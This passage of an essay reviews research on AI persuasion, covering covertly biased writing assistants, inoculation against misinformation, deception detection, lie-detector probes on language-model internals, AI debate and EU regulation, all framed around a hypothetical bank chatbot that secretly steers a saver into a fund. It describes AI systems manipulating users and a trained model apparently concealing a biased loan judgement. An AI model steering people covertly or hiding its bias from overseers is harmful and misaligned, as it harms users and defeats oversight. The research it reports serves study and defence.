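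In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 45% of people whose writing assistant favoured social media later said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Most of those who used the assistant thought it hadn't affected their argument. Haste explains only part of the influence, because people who spent four to six minutes on their posts also wrote more in line with the assistant's view.

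That experiment didn't include a warning, but a later one from the same university did. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell wrote the later study, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. It appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026 and covered subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers warned some people beforehand that the AI would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. Mor Naaman, who worked on both experiments, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" and that attitudes still shifted.

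One possible reason is that users turn the suggestions into their own words. Jakesch and colleagues mention the theory that people with weak opinions work out what they think partly by observing their own behaviour. Someone who has just written three sentences in defence of social media may conclude that she likes it. She regards the post as her own, so she doesn't apply a warning about the assistant to it. Scientific American describes the warning as one about misinformation. If that is right, people may also have looked for false statements, which a one-sided suggestion needn't contain.

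### Why some warnings work better than others

No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so any explanation of why DISARM worked and the others mostly didn't is partly guesswork. The most obvious difference is what each warning identifies. Telling readers that a machine wrote a text gives them no reason to discount its argument. A warning that the assistant is biased does give them a reason, but they still don't know which sentences to doubt. DISARM identified a particular phrase, how it might be influencing the reader, and the aim behind it. For the woman with the savings, the equivalent would be a note under the third mention of inflation saying that the chatbot is trying to sell her a risky fund and hasn't mentioned losses.

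Timing probably matters too. At the end of the DISARM experiment, the researchers told everyone that the chatbot had been manipulating them and what it had wanted. Among people without DISARM, the intention to act on the advice then fell from 4.24 to 3.63, still higher than the 3.23 that DISARM users gave before hearing the full explanation. Learning the truth afterwards therefore undid only part of the influence, even though the researchers stated it more bluntly than the interface had. But early warning isn't enough by itself, since the readers choosing a book were warned from the start.

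People also need something to fall back on when they reject the advice. DISARM users could keep the opinion they already had. Before the conversation, they rated the claim the chatbot would argue for at about 36 out of 100. Most people choosing from thousands of unfamiliar books had no prior opinion to keep, and the chatbot had made the alternatives sound dull. The writing assistant's users started with an empty page, and the assistant suggested the next sentence.

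The woman with £8,000 is closer to the book buyers. If she learns what the bank wants but knows of no other option, she can buy the fund anyway or leave the money in her current account, where, as the chatbot correctly told her, inflation will reduce its value. The warning would help her more if she had already found a cheaper fund elsewhere.

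## Whether people can learn to resist

A warning like the one Smith and colleagues built into their interface protects people only while somebody provides it. Training could do more if people still remembered it months later, in conversations without a warning. Premise 2 is that people reduce their own weaknesses too slowly. Psychologists have been testing since about 1960 whether individuals can reduce them at all.

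### Inoculation, from toothbrushing to Instagram

Inoculation means exposing people to weakened examples of a manipulative technique so that they resist it later. The American psychologist William McGuire began with beliefs that hardly anyone had heard questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. In an experiment he published with Demetrios Papageorgis in 1961, students normally rated their agreement with such beliefs at about 12.6 on a 15-point scale. Reading an attack on a belief lowered their agreement to about 6.6. Studying arguments for the belief beforehand hardly helped (7.4), but studying a few weak objections and replies to them kept agreement at 10.3.

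McGuire compared this to a vaccine, which prepares the body by exposing it to a weakened virus. In a second experiment, the protection was nearly as strong when the attack used objections the students hadn't seen before, so they had apparently learned more than replies to particular objections.

McGuire had to know in advance which belief an attacker would target. Newer versions of his method teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, so the lesson applies to any subject. In the online game *Bad News*, the player poses as a publisher of fake news and has to attract followers without losing credibility. Over about 15 minutes, she uses six techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonation. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos with the same purpose, on techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies (*Psychological inoculation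 improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022).

*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, which combines 40 studies with a total of 85,373 participants, finds modest short-term effects. Inoculation reduced how credible people found misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations, and their willingness to share it by 0.23.

Results from real social media are harder to interpret. When YouTube showed some of the videos as adverts, viewers did about 5% to 10% better than other users at naming the technique in a quiz within a day. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain on Instagram. The researchers showed young British users a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, with the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". In a later quiz, 59.6%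 of people who had seen the video identified the manipulation in a new headline, compared with 38.2% of those who hadn't.

Only about 1% of the users who could have answered the quiz did so. The team could not assign people to the groups purely at random, and it counted viewers only if they had watched at least half the video, so those viewers may already have been more interested in the subject. The quiz had only one question, about a headline that really was manipulative, so someone who had come to see manipulation everywhere would also have answered it correctly.

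### More discerning or more suspicious?

Suppose a woman judges 100 fake headlines and 100 true ones before and after playing an inoculation game. The table shows two ways she might catch ten more fakes the second time.

| | Fake headlines she calls fake (hits) | True headlines she calls fake (false alarms) | Correct verdicts (of 200) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 70 | 20 | 150 | 1.37 |
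| After, if she is only more suspicious | 80 | 30 | 150 | 1.37 |
| After, if she is more discerning | 80 | 20 | 160 | 1.68 |

A researcher who looked only at the fake headlines would see the same improvement in both cases. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) argued that researchers studying inoculation games had made roughly this mistake. Some had collected ratings of true news but left them out of the main analysis.

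Researchers reanalysed five studies of the game *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19. They measured players' sensitivity, or how well they told true news from fake, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect judgement). In one experiment, sensitivity was 0.88 both before and after the game, but players became more inclined to call news fake. Their response bias rose from −0.16 to 0.14, on a scale from −1 (calls everything true) to 1 (calls everything fake). In the largest study, with 13,564 players, sensitivity rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91. However, that study used three invented fake headlines and only two true ones, both about major news events that players may have known too well to doubt.

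Other teams then collected new data. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, had 353 Canadian students play either *Bad News* or Tetris. *Bad News* reduced belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true ones by 0.51, but did not change students' ability to tell them apart.

An Indian study of 1,002 people was the main exception, with a gain in sensitivity of 0.45 standard deviations. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, suspected that the headlines after the game were easier to judge than those before it. They gave 150 Indian participants the same headlines but randomly varied which set came first, and the gain disappeared. With a sample of this size, they could have missed a very small effect.

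The inoculation researchers have replied with a larger analysis. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved sensitivity without making people more suspicious overall.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article about the dispute, Stafford says this result improved his opinion of inoculation. His one reservation is that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, so they may share a flaw. For example, if their fake headlines were unrealistically easy to recognise, people could learn to spot them without getting any better at judging real news. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that pooled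 30 experiments, reached the opposite conclusion to Simchon and colleagues. It found that inoculation made people stricter but no better at telling true news from false, whereas paying them for correct answers improved that ability without making them stricter. If that is right, some people can already judge news better than they usually do, but don't make the effort.

Both sides accept that inoculated people reject more false headlines. They disagree over a gain in sensitivity that would be small anyway. In Seabrooke and colleagues' list of *Bad News* experiments, only the Indian one measured a gain above 0.2 standard deviations. Headlines are also a favourable test, because a crude fake often contains the techniques that the game teaches, whereas the bank's chatbot makes true and friendly remarks about inflation.

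### How long the effect lasts

Inoculation typically wears off within weeks, according to *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*. It cites research in which the benefits of a misinformation game were gone after two months, but lasted at least three months when people were tested repeatedly. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed up 11,759 people in five experiments on written messages, games and videos. They think the effect lasts about as long as people remember the lesson, and that reminders can extend it.

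The lasting effect may not be better judgement. In the experiment from the research on repeated testing, sensitivity stayed at 0.88 and suspicion rose, but those figures are averages over all the tests after the game. On Instagram, people who had watched the video were still about 22 percentage points ahead after five months, but the people who answered then were probably not the same people who answered the first time.

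van der Linden and colleagues also mention evidence that short lessons about a single tactic last longer than broader ones, because people find them easier to remember. This is awkward for anyone hoping to prepare people for AI systems, since nobody knows which single tactic to teach.

### People who think they can't be fooled

People may also ignore training because they don't think they need it. Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues studied this in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). They taught students to ask whether the authority in an advert was a real expert on the product or only looked like one, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. Afterwards, students found the adverts with false experts less persuasive and those with real experts more persuasive. General suspicion can't explain this, because it would have made both kinds less persuasive. In a second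 experiment, the training still had an effect days later, outside the laboratory.

The students thought they were less vulnerable to deceptive adverts than other people. In the third experiment, the researchers told some students that they were vulnerable and demonstrated it to others. In the demonstration, students gave their opinion of an advert, and the researchers then pointed out that anyone who had found it convincing had trusted the "stockbroker" without asking whether he really was one. Training worked best after this demonstration.

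A similar lesson about chatbots would be easy to build. For example, a banking regulator could let people take advice from a practice chatbot and then show them its secret instructions. But the students had an easier task, because they could see the false expert in the advert, whereas a chatbot's user can't see its instructions.

### Practice with the right answers

Training also makes people slightly better at detecting lies. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016), a meta-analysis of 30 studies by Valerie Hauch and colleagues, found that training raised accuracy by about 0.33 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis by Mark Frank and Thomas Feeley put the gain at about four percentage points, which would take the average untrained judge from 54% to 58%. In the 2016 analysis, trained people caught more lies and judged truths about as well as before, so they had become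 more discerning as well as more suspicious. Training helped most when it taught people to examine what a speaker said, which fits the evidence that most of the useful information is in the words.

People learned faster when they judged edited photographs. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*, showed 268 people 32 images each, half of them altered. People without feedback classified an average of 18.0 correctly, only slightly better than guessing. Those told of their mistakes as they went averaged 22.1, and the improvement appeared within the first four images. Because half the images were genuine, greater suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Adding a short lesson on how the images had been edited raised the average only to 22.3. The researchers didn't test whether people kept the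 skill.

Feedback has helped people less with judging news. In one experiment in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and Maertens, 2024), people who played *Bad News* and did feedback exercises improved their sensitivity by only 0.06 standard deviations. This may be because a false headline can look exactly like a true one, whereas an edited photograph often contains a visible flaw.

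The people best at recognising AI text never took a course in it. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles, half of them AI-written, to five people who often used chatbots for writing. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI text had been rewritten to disguise it. People who seldom used chatbots did little better than guessing. The skilled readers noticed words that chatbots use often, but also judged how formal, original and clear the writing was.

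Frequent users get unusual practice at recognising machine-written text, because they see hundreds of examples that they asked for and know a machine wrote. Users seldom get such feedback on whether a chatbot has steered them. The woman with the savings may learn that her fund did badly, but bad luck could explain that, and she may never see the bank's instructions.

Being able to spot AI writing also doesn't help people who don't think to look for it. The readers in Russell and colleagues' study knew that some of the articles were AI-written, but in Zhu and Molnar's email experiments, frequent AI users were no more suspicious than other participants.

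### Training against AI persuasion

General knowledge of AI may not protect people much. In Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (2024), *Resistance Against Manipulative AI*, players answered quiz questions with hints from a language model, knowing that some hints could be misleading. They followed a third of the 1,373 deceptive hints. People at a machine-learning conference did not detectably outperform visitors to an event mostly for high-school students, but the conference supplied only 48 games, too few to reveal a modest advantage. Players who had seen a larger share of truthful hints were more likely to follow a deceptive one. A manipulator can exploit people's reasonable trust in an adviser with a good record by giving honest advice on everything except an important decision.

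Teaching people how a model learns may work better. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants role-played a language model being trained. An AI system then tried to persuade them in one of several situations, such as a donation request or a hotel recommendation. The exercise cut the odds of successful persuasion by 42%. For example, if the AI persuaded half of the people who hadn't done the exercise, it would persuade about 37% of those who had. The result was barely statistically significant (p = .045), so it needs to be replicated.

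Trained participants rated the hotel recommendation, which the researchers considered ethical, as more truthful than untrained participants did. That suggests they hadn't become cynical about everything an AI system told them. But in the overall result, any successful persuasion counts as a failure to resist, even when the advice was good.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a much shorter lesson and found that it helped. Randomly chosen participants read a general warning before a language model tried to change their views, and in one study others also read about that model's particular motives. But participants gave their opinions again straight after the conversation, so the result is closer to evidence about forewarning than to evidence of lasting resistance.

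### Skills that expire and habits that may not

Lessons can now spread almost as fast as software. According to *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, one campaign reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. The Instagram video cost $8.25 per thousand showings. This weakens the version of premise 2 in which each person has to learn separately and slowly. But most viewers gain little from a video, and many soon forget it.

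Some skills also go out of date. Lists of chatbots' favourite words and tips about badly drawn hands in AI images are useful only until developers remove those flaws. Frequent users are better placed because they keep practising on current models. Emotional language and scapegoating are very old techniques and will probably remain common. But recognising them is little help against a chatbot that can persuade people without them, like those in the Google DeepMind experiments that changed people's minds with few recognisable tactics.

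Habits such as checking, delaying and declining to engage don't depend on recognising a tactic, so they should last longer. Schools can teach checking. Sam Wineburg and colleagues (2022) gave American high-school students six lessons in looking up who is behind an unfamiliar website instead of studying the site itself, and the students became better at judging sources than classmates who had ordinary lessons. But checking can backfire. Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024) found that people who searched online to evaluate a false news story became more likely to believe it, partly because some searches returned other unreliable pages. Checking a chatbot's advice by asking the same chatbot is even less reliable.

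Delay gives a customer time to ask somebody else and lets some of the persuasion wear off. In the British debates, most of the AI persuaders' effect had gone some months later. Few people would wait that long to invest £8,000, and a single night may remove very little of the effect, so asking somebody else probably matters more. Declining to engage is the simplest habit, because a chatbot that persuades by supplying dozens of facts can't do so once the customer has closed the window.

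The main weakness of habits such as waiting before accepting an offer is that people have to keep them when it is inconvenient. A chatbot could say that the offer ends at midnight, or that waiting is sensible for most people but unnecessary for someone so well informed. A saver who treats the rule as fixed doesn't have to rebut these arguments, though she will occasionally lose a good offer that really did end at midnight.

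### The cost of distrusting everything

Blanket distrust does much more harm. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 headlines are fake and that the woman in the earlier table has become more suspicious without getting better at telling true headlines from fake ones. She will catch five more fakes (40 instead of 35) but reject 95 more true headlines (285 instead of 190).

Whether that trade-off is bad depends on what the headlines are about. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compare two mistakes from the pandemic. Some people believed that 5G phone masts caused COVID-19, and a few of them damaged masts. Others disbelieved sound evidence that vaccines worked and refused vaccination. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham consider the second mistake far more harmful. Similarly, a saver who dismisses all financial advice avoids her bank's expensive fund but may leave her money losing value for 20 years.

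The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a more selective kind of distrust in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He describes reading books of fringe ancient history and finding each one convincing. The rebuttals then convinced him too, until the replies to them won him back. This ended when he read several cranks whose theories contradicted one another but seemed about equally persuasive. They couldn't all be right, so he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in that field and stopped trying.

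Alexander's reasoning is sound within its limits. If a false argument would seem just as convincing to him as a true one, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep his previous view. He thinks most people do this by instinct, and that clever people who follow every argument to its conclusion are more likely to end up with extreme beliefs. A chatbot that can argue well for any position gives everyone more reason to adopt his policy. People can also use the chatbot to find out where they need the policy, by asking for the best case for each side and seeing whether both convince them.

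The policy protects false beliefs as well as true ones. Someone who has decided never to be argued out of his views on vaccines will resist doctors as well as manipulators. Alexander says he is glad that his helplessness covers only some subjects, and he wants some people to keep taking strange arguments seriously because new ideas often sound wrong at first.

Giving up on judging arguments also works better when a person has a reliable source to fall back on. In ancient history, Alexander could rely on the view of most historians, who had spent their careers studying the evidence. A saver who gives up on judging sales arguments needs a similar source, such as a published comparison of fund fees or an adviser who earns no commission. Without one, she would fall back on whatever she already believed, which may have come from an earlier advert.

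## Whether tools, rules and institutions can make up for human weakness

Premise 2 is easier to doubt when applied to a person together with her tools and the rules that protect her. The tools and rules can improve even if the woman with £8,000 still likes compliments just as much next year.

### Algorithms that judge people

The British game show *Golden Balls* ended with two contestants competing for a prize that averaged more than £13,000. Each secretly chose "split" or "steal". If both chose split, they shared the money. If only one chose steal, that person took everything, and if both did, neither got anything. Contestants talked for about 20 seconds before choosing, and nearly all said they would split, but 46% chose steal.

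In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) showed 615 people clips of these conversations and asked them to predict what a contestant would do. The participants were right 53.5% of the time, about as often as the judges in Bond and DePaulo's experiments. Telling some of them the correct answer after each clip didn't help. An algorithm trained on other contestants was right 65.6% of the time. It used facial expressions, voices and words, but also the contestant's age and the size of the prize, which help predict whether a person will steal but aren't signs of lying.

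In a second experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 clips. Two groups saw flags on four clips where the algorithm was confident, one group before watching and the other afterwards. Three of the four flags were correct, but participants didn't know how accurate the algorithm was.

| Correct predictions | No flags | Flags before the clip | Flags after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips the algorithm rated "very likely to steal" | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
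| Clips the algorithm rated "very likely to split" | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| All 20 clips | 54.4% | 59.2% | 55.4% |

The flags gave both groups the same information, but only the group that saw them first became significantly more accurate. Some of that group's overall lead was probably luck, since it also did about three points better on clips without flags. Of those who saw the flags first, 71% said they had followed the algorithm or combined its advice with their own view, compared with 35% of those who saw them afterwards. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think that people who see a flag first look for evidence to support it, whereas people who have already made up their minds give it little weight. If so, a wrong flag would also mislead people more if they saw it first.

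Early advice isn't always best. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, mention research in which doctors performed best when they received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis. The difference may be that a doctor's first opinion contains much knowledge worth keeping, while the opinions of people watching *Golden Balls* were barely better than guesses.

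### Language models as lie detectors

The *Golden Balls* algorithm learned from hundreds of contestants in one situation. A general-purpose language model would be more useful if it could judge any statement, but so far such models have done little better than people, and sometimes much worse. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, on recordings of people talking about their feelings towards friends. On interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic.

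That fall seems to result from response bias. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the experiments the model correctly judged 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Those rates imply a d′ of about 0.21, close to the 0.24 for human judges, so the model was about as poor as people at distinguishing lies from truths. But it tended to judge statements as lies, while people tend to believe them. If 5% of statements were lies, a judge with the model's rates would be right only 23% of the time.

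Instructions can change a model's bias without making it much more accurate. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) gave language models different theories of deception to apply to human statements. The models judged between 32.2% and 88.1% of statements to be true, depending on the theory, and the share was highest with truth-default theory. Their accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%.

More capable models haven't solved the problem either. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found no notable gain from using larger models on written statements. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025), models that reason before answering were less trusting than other models but still more trusting than people. Several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, recognised true statements well but often missed lies. Newer models may do better, but if a short statement contains few signs of lying,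 even a more capable model can't find more.

### Using a detector sensibly

Even an accurate detector helps only if people use it well. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged the honesty of statements about events such as car accidents. Each statement came with a verdict from an AI detector, which the researchers had invented so that they could control its accuracy. They measured performance as the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen truth as more honest than a randomly chosen lie, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The more accurate version of the detector scored 0.90 alone, but people who used it scored only 0.76.

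People mostly rejected the better detector's accusations. On a 100-point scale, they moved its "lie" verdicts about 17 points towards honesty, but its "truth" verdicts only about 3 points the other way. The more confident the detector was in an accusation, the further they departed from it. This is partly arithmetic, because someone who always answers near the middle of the scale will be further from a more extreme verdict. But their departures from "truth" verdicts didn't grow in the same way, so people do seem to have been especially reluctant to call someone a liar.

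People can also trust an AI detector more than another person. In Fu and Hanaki's experiment, students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from another student. They adjusted their answers more when the estimate came from ChatGPT. This improved their answers mainly when the advice was good, and they couldn't easily tell when it was. The AI-written passages came from GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT can recognise modern AI text. Commercial detectors make serious mistakes, and some have labelled the US Constitution and passages from the Bible as AI-written.

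### Looking for deception inside an AI system

Researchers can check whether an AI system is deceiving people by examining its answers, although the results from existing software that did this barely matched how much conversations had influenced people. They can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, which may reveal a plan to mislead. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider reading this reasoning a sound way to label deception in current models but doubt that it will be a complete solution in future.

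The third place is the model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers record these numbers while the model processes statements known to be true or false, then find the weighted sum of the numbers, called a probe, that best separates the true statements from the false ones. They can then apply the probe to new answers. Unlike a human judge, a probe can in principle detect a lie that sounds sincere.

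However, a probe may have learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes from earlier research on models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the easier test, the false answers came from a model told to play the character and the true ones from an ordinary assistant, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instructions. In the harder test, the model was told to play the character for both the true and the false answers.

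Another test separated truth from obedience to instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is again guessing and 1 is perfect. A score near 0 means the probe nearly always rated the false answer as more truthful.

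| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| True and false replies to the same request | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A probe that mistook obedience for truth would have a serious fault in the savings case. The bank's chatbot is following its instructions when it steers the customer, so the probe might rate it as honest. Even a perfect truth probe would not detect the steering if the chatbot made only true statements.

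The new probe did better because its training included cases where the model had to disobey an instruction to answer correctly. But von Klinski and colleagues designed it with these tests in mind, and they expect it may fail in ways they haven't thought of. They have good reason for caution, because an older probe on another model scored almost perfectly on all the tests for known confusions but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

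Researchers also struggle to find examples for testing a detector of deliberate deception. An opossum that plays dead acts on instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers often can't tell which of these a model's behaviour resembles, or whether a model told to play a liar is deceiving anyone. In one case they discuss, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. This could be a plan to hide its bias, or a habit of harsh wording that training had rewarded.

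The applicants would suffer either way. Researchers who fear that a model will plan around their tests need to know its intentions, but a bank's customer mainly needs to know which way the advice is biased. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda similarly leave sycophancy out of the problem they study, because engineers can measure it from a model's behaviour and train against it.

### Setting two AI systems against each other

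Another approach is to give the user a second AI that argues against the adviser. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate.

1. Someone asks a question with two possible answers, such as whether a fund suits a customer who may need her money within three years.
2. Two AI systems, often copies of the same model, each defend one answer.
3. They take turns to argue and to point out faults in what the other has said.
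4. A judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. If the debate is part of training, the winner gets the reward.

The hope in having two AI systems debate is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. If one system quotes a fund's three good years, the other can strengthen its case by mentioning the seven bad ones, so the customer doesn't have to think to ask about them. She would probably also be more on her guard, because each system is openly arguing to win.

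In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations, which software checked against the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. But most questions about a short story can be answered from its text, and a verified quotation is unusually good evidence.

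*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a harder subject, claims about COVID-19, and recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. Some heard a debate, and others talked to a single AI adviser arguing for one answer. Debate made judges more accurate and less likely to abandon a correct view, and those with mainstream views benefited most. Among mainstream judges who began and ended with a wrong answer, confidence rose by 20.0% after talking to the single adviser and 9.9% after a debate. Hearing both sides therefore seems to have limited the false confidence that a one-sided conversation can create.

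*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that having a cheap AI model judge the debates would lose some of the benefit, because people revised mistaken judgements and weaker models didn't.

Debate can't help when both sides miss the same thing. Two copies of a model trained on the same financial websites may both overlook a tax rule that makes the fund a bad choice. Someone also has to arrange the debate, and the bank has no reason to pay for an opponent to its chatbot. The customer would have to bring one, which she is unlikely to do unless she suspects she needs it.

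### Who checks the helper?

An assistant that protects the woman from her bank's chatbot is another AI system whose instructions she can't read. If she needs another system to check the assistant, she will need yet another to check that one, and so on. This is a serious objection to relying on tools, because the company behind a popular assistant could steer far more people than one bank can.

The usual reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 do. Similarly, an assistant might spend a long time searching the fund's reports and then show the woman the page that gives the fund's ten-year return. She can read that page without trusting the assistant.

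This works better for what the assistant says than for what it leaves out. The woman can confirm the ten-year return in a minute, but she would have to repeat the whole search to confirm that the assistant has mentioned every important drawback. Some advice can't be checked against any document. Dai, for example, worries about a subtle error in a conversation about ethics.

A second assistant is less useful if it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose two assistants each miss 10% of manipulative conversations. If their failures are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they run on the same model and miss exactly the same conversations, both will still miss 10%, and the second assistant adds only false confidence. Choosing an assistant from a different developer may help, but not if both developers trained their models on similar ratings from similar people.

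Relying too heavily on an assistant can leave someone worse off than she was before. Suppose she notices 30% of manipulative conversations by herself, and that her assistant's chance of noticing one doesn't depend on whether she does.

| Share of manipulative conversations the assistant flags | Caught if she also stays alert | Caught if she leaves it to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 60% |
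| 20% | 44% | 20% |

A good assistant protects a user even if she stops paying attention, but a poor one then does harm, and she may not know which kind she has.

People often end similar regresses by letting an institution check on their behalf. Few patients could examine a doctor's training, but a licensing body can do it once for thousands of patients and punish doctors who cheat. Similarly, an independent auditor could test an AI assistant and inspect its instructions. The woman would then have to trust the auditor, which could make mistakes or depend on the developer's fees, but she would no longer have to judge each conversation.

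### Rules that work without detection

Some protections work even if no person or machine detects the manipulation. A company can require a second employee to phone the recipient on a number already on file before approving any large payment. A fraudster with a perfect copy of the chief executive's voice may fool the first employee, but he still has to get past the phone call, so harm requires two failures, as in the weakest-link calculation. Because the rule applies to everyone, nobody has to accuse the caller of lying.

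Cooling-off periods give people time to find out what they missed. EU law lets consumers withdraw from many financial contracts made at a distance within 14 days. But it exempts products whose price depends on the financial markets, including units in investment funds, so the right to withdraw wouldn't cover the woman's purchase. The exemption is sensible because customers could otherwise wait to see whether the price fell and cancel only if it did. A compulsory wait before the sale would avoid that problem, but it would also delay customers who had already thought carefully and do little for people who never reconsider the decision.

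Governments can make advisers disclose what they stand to gain, but disclosure can backfire. Removing conflicts of interest relies less on customers' judgement. Since the end of 2012, Britain has barred financial advisers from taking commission from the providers of most investment products they recommend. Such a ban removes one reason for bad advice, but a bank that sells its own fund can still earn a fee from the fund.

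A duty of loyalty goes further by requiring an adviser to put the client's interests first, as lawyers and trustees must. English courts can make someone with such a duty hand over an unauthorised profit even if he acted honestly and the client lost nothing. If the law applied this duty to the bank's chatbot, the woman would need to show that the bank had profited from a conflict of interest she hadn't agreed to, but not that talk of inflation had changed her mind.

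The duty of loyalty would be harder to apply to sycophancy. A chatbot that praises a user's plan to buy one company's shares may have no conflict of interest, and its developer could say that it was giving the encouragement the user wanted. Courts would have to decide when loyalty requires an adviser to disappoint a client. Companies might also try to avoid the duty by describing their chatbots as sales tools or entertainment, though customers could at least learn from that description that the chatbot might not be acting in their interests.

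In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes intervening earlier, by banning research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from the data used to train AI models, so that they couldn't learn from it how to exploit people. The ban wouldn't require users to notice manipulation. Companies would have to document what they had excluded and let inspectors see random samples of their data.

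Skladany concedes that a model might discover the same weaknesses from the way people communicate. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can also learn from people's ratings how to mislead them, without being trained on any psychology. Removing the research would also make models worse at explaining manipulation to the people they were meant to protect.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

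The EU has gone beyond general consumer protection and banned some manipulative uses of AI. The European Commission's first draft of Article 5 of the AI Act, from April 2021, covered "subliminal techniques" that cause physical or psychological harm. It would not have covered the bank's chatbot, both because the chatbot's remarks are plainly visible and because the harm is financial. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, in *Regulating AI*, write that the European Parliament proposed a much wider ban in June 2023, adding purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques and replacing the two kinds of harm with "significant harm".

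The final law kept these changes, and the ban has applied since February 2025, nearly four years after the first draft. Chatbots became common during that time, which supports the weaker form of premise 2, that institutions can improve but may do so too slowly. But lawmakers did widen the ban before it took effect.

Under the first part of the article, a regulator has to show that the AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The regulator also has to show that the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Finally, the technique has to lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision has to cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

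Suppose the woman's bank operates in the EU. Investigators who obtained its secret instruction would have good evidence of purpose, but they might not know to look for it, because customers who don't notice the manipulation won't complain. Without such an instruction, lawyers could argue about whether unplanned flattery counts as a "purposefully manipulative" technique, even though the article covers effects as well as aims.

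The technique may also be hard to classify. Zhong and colleagues complained that Parliament's version left its main terms undefined. They suggested that manipulation distorts how a person judges, while deception gives her false information to judge from. By that definition, a chatbot that picks out a fund's good years doesn't deceive anyone, because the figures are true. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot had distorted the customer's judgement, and the bank would reply that it had only given her reasons to invest.

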